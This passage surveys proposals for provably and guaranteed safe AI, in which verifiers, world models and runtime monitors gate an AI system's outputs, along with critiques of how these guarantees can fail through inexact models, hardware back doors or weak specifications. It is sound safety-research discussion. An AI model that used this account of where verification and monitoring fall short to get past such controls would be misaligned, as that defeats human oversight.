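A maker may not need to understand a network if something reliable checks what it does. The filter that replaces "drive" with "stop" at a red light works whatever the robot computes. Some researchers want to protect people from powerful AI systems in a similar way. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people should deploy advanced AI only with code that comes with a proof of safety. Under this proposal, an AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

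Tegmark and Omohundro support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which everything the premises entail has a proof. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. Their conclusion holds for a finite digital machine if the premises describe it completely and allow only inputs that can really occur. For a robot in the street, a missing proof may show only that the premises leave something out, such as how well the brakes work.

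*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. In the terms used for robots, these are an environment model, a specification and a way of producing derivations. The network itself could remain obscure. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains, the AI system's outputs would have to pass through these components before they could affect the world.

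Dickson objects, much as Fetzer did, that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. With it they could guarantee that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson writes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

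The reply accepts that guarantees are about a model but denies that the model has to be exact. The model can be a "sound overapproximation", which allows for everything that might really happen and some things that can't. The limit of 2 for the tiny network, for example, was true but higher than necessary. Similarly, a model might establish only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, not its exact value. This answers part of Dickson's objection, because a maker can do without complete measurements. But someone still has to know that the limits are true, and even a cautious figure for a robot's brakes can be wrong on ice.

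The two sides are far apart on biology. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested machines that make DNA but provably can't make certain dangerous kinds. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. He notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The reply proposes the much smaller task of checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the virus if one could. It acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. A cautious specification like this can make the problem smaller, but a DNA sequence could also do harm in other ways, for instance by coding for a toxin.

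Dickson also read the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answered in a comment that the specification can include probabilities, so a system might guarantee only that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. That promise is more modest and more believable, but it still depends on the world model, and the real chance of harm could be higher than stated if the model is wrong.

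The reply therefore adds further protection, such as a monitor with a cautious fallback, as in ModelPlex. Another design uses two controllers, an advanced one and a simple one that the maker trusts. The verifier only has to confirm, a couple of steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced one is always safe. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called claims of useful sound approximations "risible", and thought that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second criticism seems mistaken, because a guarantee may rest on false premises, and a monitor can catch some of them.

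Both sides agree that writing detailed models takes enormous work. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but to help with models and specifications only when it is too late. The reply is more optimistic, but still calls for human experts to remain in charge and be able to inspect the models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote formal models of games. Of these, 134 out of 135 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The typical mistake in the games was to add rules or options that the situation didn't support. In more open situations, most of the language models left things out. The test was small and the researchers wrote it by hand, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that passing a formal check is weak evidence that an AI-written model fits the situation.

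Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. The reply suggests cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware, which could confirm that the machine runs the approved program, but the buyer would then have to trust the hardware.

Some critics object only to the size of the claims. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. The reply itself recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but describes it as unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". On that view, the verifier could stop a model from overloading a power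 line but not from giving a user dangerous advice.

ARIA, a British research agency, launched the Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop these ideas, but has since narrowed its scope. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help. The programme put more effort into its tools for modelling and verification instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. Programs and chips are easier to describe than a street because engineers build them to follow written designs.
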